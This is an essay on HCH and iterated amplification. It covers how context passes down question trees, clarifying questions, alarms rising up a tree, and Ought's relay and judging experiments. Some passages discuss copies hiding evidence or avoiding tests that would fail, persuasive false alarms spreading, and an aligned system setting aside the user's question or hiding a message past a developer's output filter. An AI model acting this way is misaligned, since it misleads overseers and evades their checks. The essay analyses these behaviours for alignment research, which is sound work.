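If a node answers badly because it knows too little about the rest of the tree, its parent could tell it more. The options range from a one-line note about the purpose of a question to a command that lets a node search the whole tree. The more a node receives, the longer it must spend reading, and someone still has to recognise which parts matter.

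Ought mentions a node that doesn't know which unit would be most useful to its parent. Suppose a user asks, "Can I take my boat to Skerry and back on Saturday?" The top node knows that the tank holds 60 litres, and asks a child how much fuel the trip will use. That child looks up the engine, notes "2 litres per nautical mile", and asks its own child, "How far is it from the harbour to Skerry?" That node could truthfully reply "22 kilometres", "12 nautical miles" or "an hour by ferry". Its parent can convert kilometres but can't work out the fuel from the ferry's travel time. If the reply is just "22", the parent may take it for nautical miles and report that the round trip needs 88 litres, when it needs 48.

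### From a note of purpose to the whole chain

One approach is to pass no extra context and word each subquestion so that it needs no explanation. Ought's *Asking subquestions*, part of a tutorial on programs that combine calls to language models, uses a prompt for subquestions that "stand alone". Ought's *Answering subquestions* then gives the model only the subquestion to answer. In Ought's example, about the effect of creatine on cognition, the model wrote five subquestions. One was "What is cognition?", which anyone can answer without the original question, but they might write about theories of the mind when the parent needed to know which memory tests to look for. Another, "How does creatine affect cognition?", keeps the context only because it repeats almost the whole original question.

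A parent can add a note explaining why it is asking, such as "I'm working out how much fuel my boat will use." The child then knows to measure the route by sea and ignore the ferry. Christiano's rewording of the question about the user's values likewise lets the child know that V is a guess about a real person. But the parent has to choose what to put in the note, and may leave out something the child needs. The note about fuel doesn't ask for the distance in nautical miles, because the parent can see the words "per nautical mile" and doesn't notice that the child can't.

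*LCM* (2026) describes a system in which language models hand tasks to sub-agents. A model that delegates a single task has to state which part it is handing over and which it is keeping. The rule is meant to prevent endless delegation by making every task smaller than the one above it, but it could also help with context. If the parent wrote that it was keeping "multiply the distance by litres per nautical mile", a child who read this would know that the distance should be in nautical miles.

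Parents may also get better at writing subtasks with practice. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes how to train a language model to delegate to new copies of itself, including how to word the subtask each copy receives. Such training could teach a parent to mention units routinely, but is less likely to help with a detail that matters only once.

The tree could instead copy the root question to every node. The node with the chart would then see "and back" and "on Saturday", which its parent left out, and might look for anything that will affect boats that day. But it wouldn't know which part of the problem it was working on. Its parent might want the distance to calculate fuel, or to check whether the boat can return before dark, in which case an answer in hours would be better. Copying the root question also preserves any flaw in the user's wording, which is one reason critics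 doubt these repairs are enough.

A node could fill in the missing steps if it received every question on the path from the root. Vaniver suggested this in the comments on paulfchristiano's post about HCH, calling it "the whole stack trace so far". A stack trace is the list of unfinished function calls that programmers use to find bugs. Vaniver mainly wanted to catch circular dependencies, where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. A node that finds its own question earlier in the list can stop, although it may miss the repetition if the question has been reworded.

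In the boat example, the chain of questions shows that the parent is calculating fuel. It still doesn't show the unit, because it leaves out whatever a node learns after receiving its question, and the parent looked up the engine after that point.

In *ReCAP* (2025), a method for language model agents, the model writes down its thoughts and an ordered list of subtasks. If a subtask needs further splitting, the model works on it with the earlier context, its thoughts and the whole list still in its context. A list that read "find the distance, then multiply by litres per nautical mile" would show that the distance should be in nautical miles. After each subtask, ReCAP puts the rest of the parent's plan back into the context so that the model can revise it.

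### Letting the node look for itself

With a pointer to its parent, the child can open the parent's workspace, see "2 litres per nautical mile" and reply "12 nautical miles". The parent doesn't have to predict what the child will want to know.

A pointer to data is not enough for this. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system that stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment, so a model can examine a very long document piece by piece. The model can also call another copy of itself with a new prompt. If that prompt contains a page of the document but no explanation, the copy is in the same position as the node with the chart.

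Ought's "reflect" command gives a node the most context. It turns the tree into data, which can include the node's ancestors. For example, the node can then have a child work out from that data which unit would be most useful. Ought thought this could partly replace asking the parent.

Reflection can also reach other branches. Suppose another branch is checking conditions for Saturday, and one of its nodes finds that a race will close the direct channel, adding five nautical miles each way. Its parent passes on only "Calm all day, safe to sail." The trip is now 34 nautical miles and needs 68 litres, more than the tank holds. Neither the questions above the node with the chart nor the workspaces of its ancestors mention the race. With "reflect", the node with the chart could search the tree for anything about the route and find the race, provided the other branch had already done its work.

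Ought noted that reflection relies on nodes having written down most of what they know. If the parent wrote only "engine: 2 litres" and kept the rest in mind, nobody can recover the unit from the tree. Reflection was also still only planned when Ought described Affable, the prototype that replaced Patchwork.

### Fifteen minutes of reading

Suppose each level of the tree adds 300 words of questions, notes and replies, and that people read 250 words a minute. A node ten levels down has 3,000 words of context, which takes 12 of its 15 minutes to read. A node twelve levels down has 36 seconds left for its own question after reading its context.

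Shorter kinds of context cost much less. The table assumes a root question of 50 words, and 30 words for a note or any other question:

| What a node ten levels down reads | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Note of purpose | 30 | 7 seconds |
| Root question | 50 | 12 seconds |
| Parent's workspace | 300 | 1 minute 12 seconds |
| The ten questions above it | about 320 | 1 minute 17 seconds |
| The workspaces of all ten ancestors | 3,000 | 12 minutes |
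| Every workspace in a tree of 10,101 | about 3 million | 202 hours |

Ought's early trials with several users had tighter limits. Participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace, which is enough to read 375 words. Ought then became more optimistic about limiting the amount of text instead, for example to 400 characters in and out, or around 70 words. The root question and a note would already exceed that limit.

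A node that runs short of time would normally split its question further, but this gives its children even more to read. The problem is worst in trees that add a level for every step of a program. After a thousand steps, a chain of 30-word questions takes two hours to read.

Summaries can keep the reading time constant. If every parent condenses what it received into 300 words, each node spends 72 seconds reading, however deep the tree is. But each parent has to decide what to keep without knowing what the nodes further down will need. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each rewriting, it has only a 39% chance of surviving the nine rewritings it takes to reach the tenth level.

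In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models at OpenAI to summarise novels in sections. A model given a passage from the middle of a book might not know what had happened so far, so they also gave it summaries of the earlier passages. This helped, but adding the original text of those passages worked less well because the models couldn't take in enough of it to be useful.

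The summaries had gaps, however. Wu and colleagues describe small signs of love or resentment that build into a main theme over a whole book but are each too minor for a chapter summary. A model also misread a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand. It reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance.

A pointer to the rest of the chapter would have helped only if the model had opened it, and a reader who thinks the passage is about marriage has no obvious reason to look. If every node always reads a note of purpose, the root question and its parent's workspace, no node has to suspect a problem first. This reading comes to 380 words, or about a minute and a half, at any depth, which seems worthwhile. It would settle the unit in the boat example but would not reveal the closed channel.

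### The bootstrapping problem

A node can delegate most of the reading. To find the unit, it could give each of its ten ancestors' workspaces to a different child and ask, "Does this mention a unit of distance?" Each child reads 300 words, and the node reads ten short replies. This works because the node knows what to look for.

The question "Is there anything in this tree that I should know?" is much harder to answer. A child who reads that a race will close a channel can't tell that this matters unless it also knows that someone elsewhere in the tree is measuring a route through that channel. So somebody has to compare workspaces. A tree of 10,101 workspaces contains about 51 million pairs. At 600 words a pair, reading them all would take two million hours, roughly 800 times as long as the original work.

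People could search more cleverly, for instance by sorting the workspaces by place and date, but someone would still have to choose the categories and recognise that "the direct channel" and "from the harbour to Skerry" belong together. This leads to what Ought called a bootstrapping issue. Good reasoning about large computations would help repair the tree's decompositions, but that reasoning also has to happen in small pieces, so it may not work until the decompositions are repaired. The search also creates new workspaces, which can fail in the same ways as the ones being inspected.

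Growing the tree gradually may offer a way around this. One person can read an entire 12-workspace tree in just under 15 minutes, and may spot a clash without being told what to look for. People could turn the faults they find into questions to ask about larger trees. How far this helps depends on whether large trees fail in the same ways as small ones, and a tree of 12 workspaces has few distant branches that could clash.

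### More to corrupt and less to reuse

If every node receives the same context, that context can mislead all of them. For example, the root question might contain an argument that would turn its reader against the project. Splitting the question into subquestions might keep most nodes from seeing the whole argument, but copying the question to every node exposes them all to it.

Passing context down also undermines Christiano's argument for security in *Universality and security amplification*, which relies on nobody being able to guess the parent's question from the child's. If the child's text includes the parent's question, only one parent could have sent it. With 16 subquestions per question, his inequality then becomes

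µ(Q′) > µ(Q) / 32, and so k(Q′) < k(Q) + 5

The argument works only if each child's question is less complex than its parent's, but this bound would allow a child's question to be up to five bits more complex.

Less hostile material can spread the same way. If the user adds, "I think it's about ten miles", every node that reads the root question may lean towards ten. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* uses separate contexts partly to protect against this kind of bias.

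Added context also makes it harder to reuse saved answers, because the same input comes up less often. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used question-answering to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The saved responses were then enough to evaluate every other expression automatically, including ones that run forever. If each workspace had also contained the root question, the saved responses would not have applied to a third expression.

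In the translation example, if each node receives only its own phrase, the 20-word sentence gives 210 different inputs. If each node also receives the chain of phrases above it, the same phrase counts as a new input whenever the tree reaches it by a different series of cuts. The number of inputs then triples with every extra word, and 20 words give 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion.

Pointers avoid this loss of reuse as long as nobody opens them. Ought points out that if a person chose an action without seeing what was behind a pointer, the tree can reuse that action whatever is behind it. But a node that never opens the pointer to its parent gets no help from the context. Once the node with the chart has seen the engine's consumption, the tree can reuse its reply only where the parent's workspace is the same.

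Some of the lost reuse was harmful anyway. When the context includes whether the headache tablets are for an adult or a child, the tree has to answer the question separately for each, and it should, because the right answer may differ.

### What changes in iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, any context that a child receives becomes part of the input to the trained model, X. X has no 15-minute limit, and some of this context would take little compute to add. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, X processed the facts behind a task once and reused that work for every question about them, which made training about ten times as fast. X could process the root question along with these facts, since the root question is the same for every node below it. The chain of questions differs from node to node, so X would have to process it separately for each one.

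But H, the person who splits the questions, teaches X how to use the context, and H still has limited time. If H writes the same reply whatever the purpose is, X will learn to ignore the purpose.

The training questions would also have to change. Christiano and colleagues say the designer is responsible for choosing questions that cover both what people care about and all the subquestions that come up. With added context, the training questions must also cover different combinations of question and purpose. For example, a thousand subquestions that could each serve a hundred purposes make 100,000 inputs. X may not need to see every combination, but it needs enough to learn how the purpose affects the answer.

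Stack traces and "reflect" are also hard to use in training, because in each round H splits a question only once and X answers the parts directly. The question has no ancestors, so there is no chain to pass down as a stack trace. X's answers leave no workspaces, so there is hardly any tree to examine with "reflect". Designers would have to record chains of questions from complete trees or make them up.

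X might then learn to rely on accidental features of those chains. Yang and colleagues proved that a model can predict perfectly on complete records like the ones it trained on and still fail when given one of the same subproblems by itself. Such a model has learned where the answer tends to appear in the record, not how to work it out. Similarly, if every training question about an island came from a sailor, X might learn to give all distances to islands in nautical miles, even to a swimmer who needs metres.

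A model that sees only the subproblem can't learn this kind of shortcut, but it also can't learn to take the purpose into account. To teach a model to use the purpose without learning the shortcut, designers would need some examples where a different purpose changes the right answer to the same question, and others where the surrounding context changes but the right answer does not.

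## Can a copy send questions or objections back up the tree?

Passing context down helps a node only if someone has guessed what it will need. A node that notices a problem can instead raise it with the copy that asked the question. In weak HCH it can do this only in its reply, while in strong HCH the two copies can exchange several messages.

Suppose a parent is planning a wedding and asks a child, "What does it cost to hire the marquee on 12 June?" The child finds that the hire firm has two marquees, one for 40 guests and one for 120. It doesn't know how many guests are coming, or even that there is a wedding. It has at least five choices:

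| What the child does | Reply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers literally, using the first marquee listed | "£600" | The parent plans for a tent that is too small |
| Answers the question it thinks the parent meant | "£900" | The parent can't see that this was a guess |
| Reports failure | "I can't tell which marquee you mean" | The parent has used up some of its budget and has no price |
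| Asks for clarification | "How many guests are coming?" | The parent may not know either |
| Answers a better question | "The firm's barn seats 120 and costs £400" | The parent may have had a reason for wanting a marquee |

With only two marquees, the child could also give both prices in a conditional answer.

### What counts as helpful

Ought suggests one rule for choosing a reply: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Here that agent is the parent, so the best of the five replies depends on what the parent will do with it. "£600" is good enough if the parent only wants to know whether a marquee would cost more than £2,000, but a parent about to pay a deposit needs the question about guests.

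The rule can be this short because nodes in Ought's basic design never change existing data. A node that sorts a list returns a new list and leaves the old one alone, so it can affect the rest of the tree only through its reply. If the child could correct a guest list that every branch used, the people planning the catering would have a different number of meals to order. A rule about helping the parent wouldn't be enough for the child to decide whether to make that change.

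The rule that each node should help its parent serves the user only indirectly. The help reaches the top if each parent has understood its own task. If a parent has misunderstood its task, the most helpful reply may be an unexpected objection, but the child needs some reason to suspect the mistake.

A child should ask for clarification if guessing would waste more calls on average than asking would use. Suppose asking uses two calls, one for the parent to answer and one for the child to continue, while a wrong guess wastes six. A child who is 70% sure of the meaning wastes 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 calls on average by guessing, so it should guess. A child who is 60% sure wastes 2.4 and should ask. This assumes that the parent discovers the mistake. If it doesn't, the mistake may end up in the final answer, which could do far more harm than the wasted calls. The child can reduce this risk by stating its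 assumption in its answer, such as "£900, assuming more than 40 guests."

AI assistants face the same decision with their users. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) call it challenging, partly because it depends on the individual user's demands. A node has an advantage because it would be interrupting a copy of itself, but it usually doesn't know how much depends on the answer.

### Replies that admit failure

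In the comments on paulfchristiano's post about HCH, Vaniver suggested that a copy could send back "I didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem you gave me." In the three-lemma example, the parent may get back proofs, disproofs or reports that a lemma is still undecided, and can then write its conclusion or send out new questions. If a copy fails to prove one lemma, the parent knows to look for a proof that doesn't need it.

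If a copy reports only that it failed, the parent can't tell whether the question was unclear, too hard or impossible to answer. A reply such as "The firm lists two marquees, and I can't tell which you mean" is more useful, because the parent can see what to add. A copy that runs out of budget could use its last reply to ask for more and explain what it would do with the extra budget.

Weak HCH therefore allows a clumsy form of conversation. The parent reads the first copy's question, "How many guests are coming?", and asks a new copy, "What does it cost to hire a marquee for 90 guests on 12 June?" The new copy has no memory of the first copy's work, but its question includes the number of guests, so the ceiling on the success rate no longer applies.

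### Follow-up messages

In strong HCH, the parent can reply to the same copy instead of starting again with a new one. Ought separates creating a node from sending it a message. The parent first gets a pointer, @1, to a node that hasn't read anything yet. It sends @1 the question about the marquee and receives "How many guests are coming?" together with a new pointer, @2, to the node as it is after that exchange. It then sends "90" to @2 and receives "£900" and a third pointer, @3.

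All three pointers still work. If the couple later consider a smaller wedding, the parent can send "35" to @2 and get back "£600" from a node that remembers the original question but has never seen the figure of 90 guests. This lets a parent compare answers to different clarifications without one influencing the other.

Real people can't return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought would again use different workers for different messages and lose whatever the earlier workers didn't write down.

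Messages can also contain pointers to nodes, so a child with a pointer to its parent can send a question upwards. But each message creates a new version of the recipient and leaves the old version unchanged. When the child asks its parent how many guests are coming, a new version of the parent reads and answers the question, while the version waiting for the price knows nothing about the exchange.

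When a child uses the pointer to send a message to its parent, the message goes to a version of the parent that takes no further part in the planning. This does no harm if the child only needs a number, but it matters if the child has an objection. Suppose the child uses the pointer to say "The field floods in June" and then returns only "£900". The parent that will use the price doesn't see the warning unless the child includes it in its reply.

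Current software for AI agents uses both arrangements. Vstorm's *Parent-Child Questions* describes a tool that lets a subagent ask its parent a limited number of questions during a task. In Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, each child works separately, and only its final summary enters the parent's context.

### Workspaces that stay open

Ought's persistent workspaces offer another way to send a doubt up the tree. Each workspace starts with an empty answer, and every worker who sees it either makes a small improvement or passes. Marks on out-of-date work spread the effects of each change through the tree.

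In the wedding example, the exchange could go like this:

1. A worker in the child's workspace changes its reply from "£600" to "Which marquee do you mean?" The system marks the parent's workspace as stale, meaning that someone needs to look at it again.
2. A worker in the parent's workspace changes the question to "What does it cost to hire the marquee for 120 on 12 June?" The system marks the child's workspace as stale.
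3. Another worker in the child's workspace replies "£900", and the parent's workspace becomes stale again.
4. A worker there corrects the total cost of the wedding.

Workers don't have to wait for each other, and the worker who answers the query doesn't have to be the one who wrote the question. But each worker sees only one workspace, so an algorithm has to choose which workspace needs attention next. Ought thinks that repeatedly looping over every workspace may be enough for the answers to become good eventually, but this could be very slow. In the three-level tree of 10,101 workspaces, a loop that always started at the top would take more than 10,000 visits to bring a query from the bottom level to the top, while following the stale marks would take two.

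The exchange might also go on for too long. Each clarification can raise another doubt, and each change can require more changes above and below it in the tree. Ought's best guess is that every workspace should start with a small budget, which its parent can increase later. An increase would mark the workspace as stale so that a worker can use the extra budget. The parent could then limit an unproductive exchange by not increasing the budget again.

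Some doubts have to go to the user, because nobody in the tree knows what the user meant by the root question. If each of the 10,101 nodes asked the user one question that took a minute to answer, the user would need about 168 hours. The questions would also interfere with one another, since each reply changes the situation for the other nodes.

One of Ought's solutions is a special pointer to the outside world that nodes can't copy. A node that passes the pointer to a child gives up its own access. Sending a message uses up the pointer, and the reply comes with a new one. This means only one node at a time can message the user, but its ancestors have to guess which branch will need to.

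The other solution is to end the computation with a question for the user and run it again with the user's reply added to the observations. Most of the tree's earlier work may still be valid, so the system can reuse it and mark only the parts that depend on the reply as stale. With this method, a copy's question reaches the user only if every level above it passes the question up.

### What training would have to include

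In iterated amplification, a clarifying question goes to whoever is one level up. Suppose a training question asks for the price of "the marquee", and the person H writes "How many guests are coming?" instead of answering. The model X learns to respond to such questions in the same way. In the next round, when H sends X a similar subquestion, H gets a clarifying question back and has to deal with it. The clarifying question reaches the user only when X is answering the root question.

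H can respond to a query by asking the subquestion again with the missing number included. But this uses up another of H's limited subquestions, so if X queries each subquestion once, H gets only half as many answers. The model H′, which learns to split questions as H does, also needs transcripts in which H receives queries and responds to them. Otherwise, H′ might mistake the query "How many guests are coming?" for the price of a marquee.

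During training, each question comes from a collection, so there is no parent to answer "90" when H writes a query. The designers would therefore also have to add examples that contain the question, the query and a reply, with different replies leading to different prices.

Sometimes H won't know the answer to X's query because the information is higher up the tree. H must then turn the query into a question for its own parent, and X learns to do the same. Training might shorten this relay. Once X has learned to respond to a question about the price of a marquee by asking how many guests are coming, H will receive that query while working on where to hold the reception, and may reply to that larger question with the same query. After enough rounds, X could respond to "Plan our wedding" by immediately asking how many guests are coming, without the query passing through several levels.

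Some older evidence suggests that models can learn the basic skill of asking for clarification. In *Assistance with Large Language Models* (2022), researchers trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to answer clear questions directly, ask for clarification of vague ones and then use the clarification. The training made its answers more accurate. The data drew on 4,749 vague questions and 14,082 clear questions representing their possible meanings, about three for each vague question. Including clear questions matters because a model that saw only vague ones could learn to ask for clarification every time.

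Those dialogues were easier than the ones in a tree because the person asking was assumed to know what the question meant. A parent in a tree may have copied the words "the marquee" from its own question without knowing which marquee was meant.

### Alarms that spread because they persuade

A node may find something that matters far beyond its own question. For example, a node pricing tent pegs might learn that the hire firm has just gone bankrupt. Under the helpfulness norm, it can include this in its reply, and its parent can pass the news on.

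The critic who argued that delegation can't replace judgement sees a danger in letting copies send messages back up the tree. A node deep in the tree might ignore its task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is persuasive, the parent passes it on, whether or not it is correct. In a huge tree, people would have limited attention for many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that most persuaded people to forward them, even if everyone in the tree had good intentions.

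A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Call the top node the first level. A node on the tenth level sends an alarm to its parent on the ninth, and eight nodes, on the ninth to second levels, have to forward it before the top node sees it. If each does so with probability r, then:

probability that the alarm arrives = r⁸

An alarm from the tenth level has a 0.4% chance of reaching the top if r = 0.5, and a 43% chance if r = 0.9. These figures are the same for true and false alarms unless the parents can tell them apart. If every node has ten children, the tenth level contains a billion nodes. Suppose one in a million of them sends a false alarm. About four of these 1,000 false alarms reach the top if r = 0.5, and about 430 if r = 0.9. Telling every node to be more cautious about passing alarms on keeps out most false ones, but a single true alarm then has almost no chance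 of reaching the top.

Parents who are only moderately good at judging alarms could do much better. If they forward true alarms with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.5, a true alarm is 1.8 times as likely as a false one to pass each level, and about 110 times as likely to reach the top of a tree with eight levels.

Persuasive wording has the same advantage if parents respond to it. Suppose ten of the 1,000 false alarms are so well written that parents forward each with probability 0.9, while they forward each of the other 990 with probability 0.5. On average, about four of the ten and about four of the 990 reach the top. The persuasive messages' share of the false alarms therefore rises from 1% at the bottom to roughly half at the top.

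The calculation also assumes that the parents decide independently. But they are copies of one person, so an argument that persuades one may persuade all eight, and the extra levels then provide hardly any protection.

True alarms are also easier to damage. "The firm went bankrupt on 3 June" is useless to the couple if someone along the way leaves out the firm's name. "Something is badly wrong, and everyone above you must know" can still have its effect with half its words missing. In another discussion of HCH, a participant made the related point that the most stable self-repairing messages would probably look like exaggerated ordinary human concerns, because people naturally restore what is missing.

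It is harder to convert someone to a new view of the world in 280 characters than in a book, but limiting the length of each reply doesn't prevent it if the parent can ask follow-up questions. The first message only has to make the parent curious enough to ask for more. The follow-up messages that help clear up misunderstandings also let the argument continue.

The opposite problem is that copies may keep valid objections to themselves. The critic expected copies to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, without meaning to deceive anyone. If they could run tests, they might avoid the ones they expected to fail, or blame a failure on a subquestion elsewhere in the tree. An answer with no stated doubts looks stronger, so parents may be more likely to pass it on.

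### Can the tree check its own alarms?

Defenders of HCH reply that its members share the same values. They have no careers to advance or rivals to undermine, so nobody has a motive to invent an emergency. This should reduce deliberate deception, but it doesn't help with sincere messages that are wrong. The critic's argument is about which messages people pass on, and a well-meaning person may pass on a frightening mistake more eagerly than a selfish one would.

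Another reply is that labour is abundant in HCH, so a parent who receives an alarm can ask many copies to investigate before forwarding it. One participant suggested putting most of the work into oversight, including training people to reason well and designing better ways to organise them. The critic answered that HCH would have to do all this work itself, and that the work seemed about as hard as the alignment problem HCH was supposed to help solve.

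That answer is convincing for oversight in general, but some alarms are easy to check. The parent can ask a child, "Is this hire firm still trading?" without a theory of good organisations. It should send only this question, so that the argument that came with the alarm can't persuade the child too. If such checks reduced the chance of forwarding a persuasive false alarm from 0.9 to 0.5 at each level, the alarm's chance of reaching the top would fall from 43% to 0.4%. But an alarm about philosophy or the distant future may contain no claim that a child could check separately.

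Another participant thought that HCH was especially vulnerable to persuasive messages because the people in it did not regularly test claims against the world. The participant therefore proposed giving them a laboratory. If they could run experiments on a large share of the subquestions, false claims would often fail a test before being passed very far up the tree.

The critic said an experimental channel would make him much more optimistic. Without one, he expected copies of himself to spend a huge part of their effort on staying grounded, although they could draw on a lot of background knowledge. He didn't think persuasive messages would cripple a society of these copies, because the copies would be watching for such messages, but he wasn't confident. He was more pessimistic about most other people, and noted that most people probably think a bureaucracy made of themselves would avoid the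 usual failures.

### Answering a better question than the user asked

A node that is free to object may also decide that the user's question isn't worth answering. In a comment on an essay about iterated amplification, one reader argued that an aligned HCH would sometimes do this. HCH receives a text and returns a text, and if it works as intended, it returns whatever a person with enormous resources would choose to write, which might not be an answer to the question.

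The reader gave a deliberately contrived example. Suppose HCH receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and the person in HCH knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. A person who cares about the world will write "42", so HCH fails at the task because it shares the user's values.

A more realistic case is a user who asks the wrong question. Suppose an accurate answer to it would improve the world, but the answer to the best question HCH can think of would improve it 1,000 times as much. The reader expected an aligned system to give the second answer. It might not answer the user's question at all, because 100,000 others could be more important. The user could ask HCH what to ask next, but HCH would then be supplying both the questions and the answers, and the reader thought this would make the user more like the tool than HCH.

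This problem grows with the amount of work the original question takes. An answer like "Paris" adds one word to a reply, so a person with something more important to say could easily include it too. If answering would take most of the tree's effort, the person has a real reason to work on something else.

The essay's author replied that an obedient assistant would be enough. On this view, the purpose of iterated amplification is to build a first generation of AI research assistants, which would help people design a better system later. Those assistants could simply work on whatever their users asked, even if the questions were plainly not the best ones. The later system could deal with badly chosen requests.

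The reader agreed that such an assistant would be acceptable, but hadn't seen an argument that iterated amplification would produce one. The usual argument for the assistant's alignment is that it imitates a person. An obedient assistant would have to stop imitating that person whenever they would rather do something else, so its safety would need a different argument.

Developers could reject any output that doesn't address the task. This would stop HCH from replying "42" to a question about France, but the person in HCH would still want to convey the number and might try to hide it in an acceptable answer. The reader also thought that a reason to depart from the task could appear suddenly. A research assistant might have none for years, until someone asked it for the information needed to complete a much more powerful AI system.

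The case for answering a different question is weaker inside the tree, because a child who replaces "What is 3 × 5019?" with a question it finds more important knows almost nothing about what its parent needs. But a child that always keeps to the exact wording will send the family with the grandmother over the footbridge. As a reasonable compromise, the child can answer the question, state its doubt in the same reply and leave the decision to the parent, who usually knows more about the purpose. The top node could do the same with the user, unless the person in HCH believed that the stakes were high enough to justify breaking the rule.

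## What have experiments and organisations shown?

To measure the loss of global context, an experimenter could give two groups the same subquestions, tell only one group what the root question was and why someone asked it, and compare the final answers. Few experiments come close to this. In some of the best-known experiments, everyone could read the original problem, or each subquestion had the same answer whatever its purpose.

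### Solving puzzles in relay

In late 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to read a shared document, add notes and edit the code before a new player took over. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, working for about 47 hours in total, and solved four of them.

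Every player could read the whole puzzle, and so had the root question, but new players lacked their predecessors' understanding. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on a puzzle without finding a mistake confined to one line of code. Finding it required understanding most of the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

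One participant gave a bleaker account to the critic who argued that delegation can't replace judgement. The participant said that people kept repeating each other's work and that the notes were mostly useless. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. The organisers' records partly support this account, since players solved only a tenth of the puzzles. But the records also include cases where players built quickly on earlier work and reached the right answer. The organisers had not rigorously compared relay with solo work, so they concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in relay than alone.

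Before anyone played, a researcher who was more hopeful about HCH had predicted difficulties. The researcher expected one hard puzzle to take a relay more than 50 times as long as a person working alone, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. Puzzles that took 45 minutes seemed more manageable to the researcher, who could imagine the fifth player ignoring the notes, working out the answer and explaining the method to the next player. The participant described something close to this.

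The results therefore shouldn't have surprised HCH's supporters, but they can't confirm the 50-fold figure. The organisers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. With a 50-fold slowdown, even a 20-minute puzzle would take nearly 17 hours. The average puzzle received only 70 minutes of work, and the longest chain lasted less than seven hours.

The choice of players also makes the failures hard to interpret. Many were strangers, and some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. They needed several attempts to learn that tidying the notes for the next player can be more useful than continuing with the puzzle.

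### Reading questions in a tree

Ought's experiments with Mosaic, its web app for trees of questions, came closer to HCH because each participant saw only one workspace at a time. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. All but one session used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours in the tree, or roughly 12 times as long. The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It thought the method was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

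It isn't clear how much of the delay came from missing context. Participants also had to write out subquestions, read the replies and work against the clock, which would have slowed them down even if everyone had known the root question. They discussed strategy in a chat too, which might have given them some of the missing context. Ought had planned to compare isolated participants with one person doing everything, which would have helped to separate the effect of isolation from the effect of splitting up the work, but these sessions didn't include that comparison.

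To save time, Ought later added "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. Oracles answered the subquestions that were least useful for testing whether decomposition works, and ordinary participants answered the rest. This lets a group reach the interesting parts of a tree within an hour. But an oracle who knows the whole passage may also notice what a parent really needs to know, so a success with oracles is weaker evidence that a tree would succeed if nobody in it had that knowledge.

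### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) next tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotes that undermined each step.

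The judges saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. Some had to say how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, while others judged one subclaim from its quotes. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The analysis used 2,722 judgements of 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought also tried shorter versions, with these results:

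| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 2 | 8% | 55% |
| The main claim with quotes | 9 of 11 | 36% | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 11 | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been correct about 51% of the time, so the improvement is modest. It may also be exaggerated, because Ought chose the best cut-off for each row after seeing the judgements. Two other cut-offs for the arguments with subclaims gave 59% and 55% accuracy. Ought doesn't claim that adding subclaims made a significant difference over quotes alone.

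The results depended so much on the cut-off because judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though arguments averaged only about four steps. Judges also tended to believe what they read, usually giving even false claims an average probability above 50%. To counter this, the setting in the last row of the table rejects an argument if roughly the most sceptical judge of any step gives that step less than a 23% chance. This works with a varied group of people, but copies of one person would probably disagree less, so a tree of copies might not include a sceptical judge.

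Some of the errors did come from missing context. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers but referred to immature people in their twenties. Other parts of the review made this clear, such as a mention that one of them had finished college. Ought describes a common pattern in which a quote alone makes a false claim look more than 60% likely, while a reader of the whole review would put it below 10%. The second expert knew the context but could reply only with short quotes, and sometimes the necessary evidence was scattered across a 5,000-character review.

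Missing context was a smaller problem, however, than gaps in the evidence that judges overlooked. Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted under one setting. It listed ambiguous or figurative quotes as a reason for three of them, but the judges had overlooked a gap in the evidence for eight. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement was reaching the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film made political statements and the reviewer was excited to see it spread. There was no subclaim that the politics was the reason for the excitement, and in fact the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A careful judge could have noticed this gap without reading the review.

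The judges also rejected 12 true claims, half of which had ambiguous or indirect evidence. One review describes a decent woman who endures a racist patient, a driver who fills the road with smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Each sentence alone reveals little about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. A reader who sees only one sentence misses this impression, much as models summarising novels missed faint signs of love or resentment.

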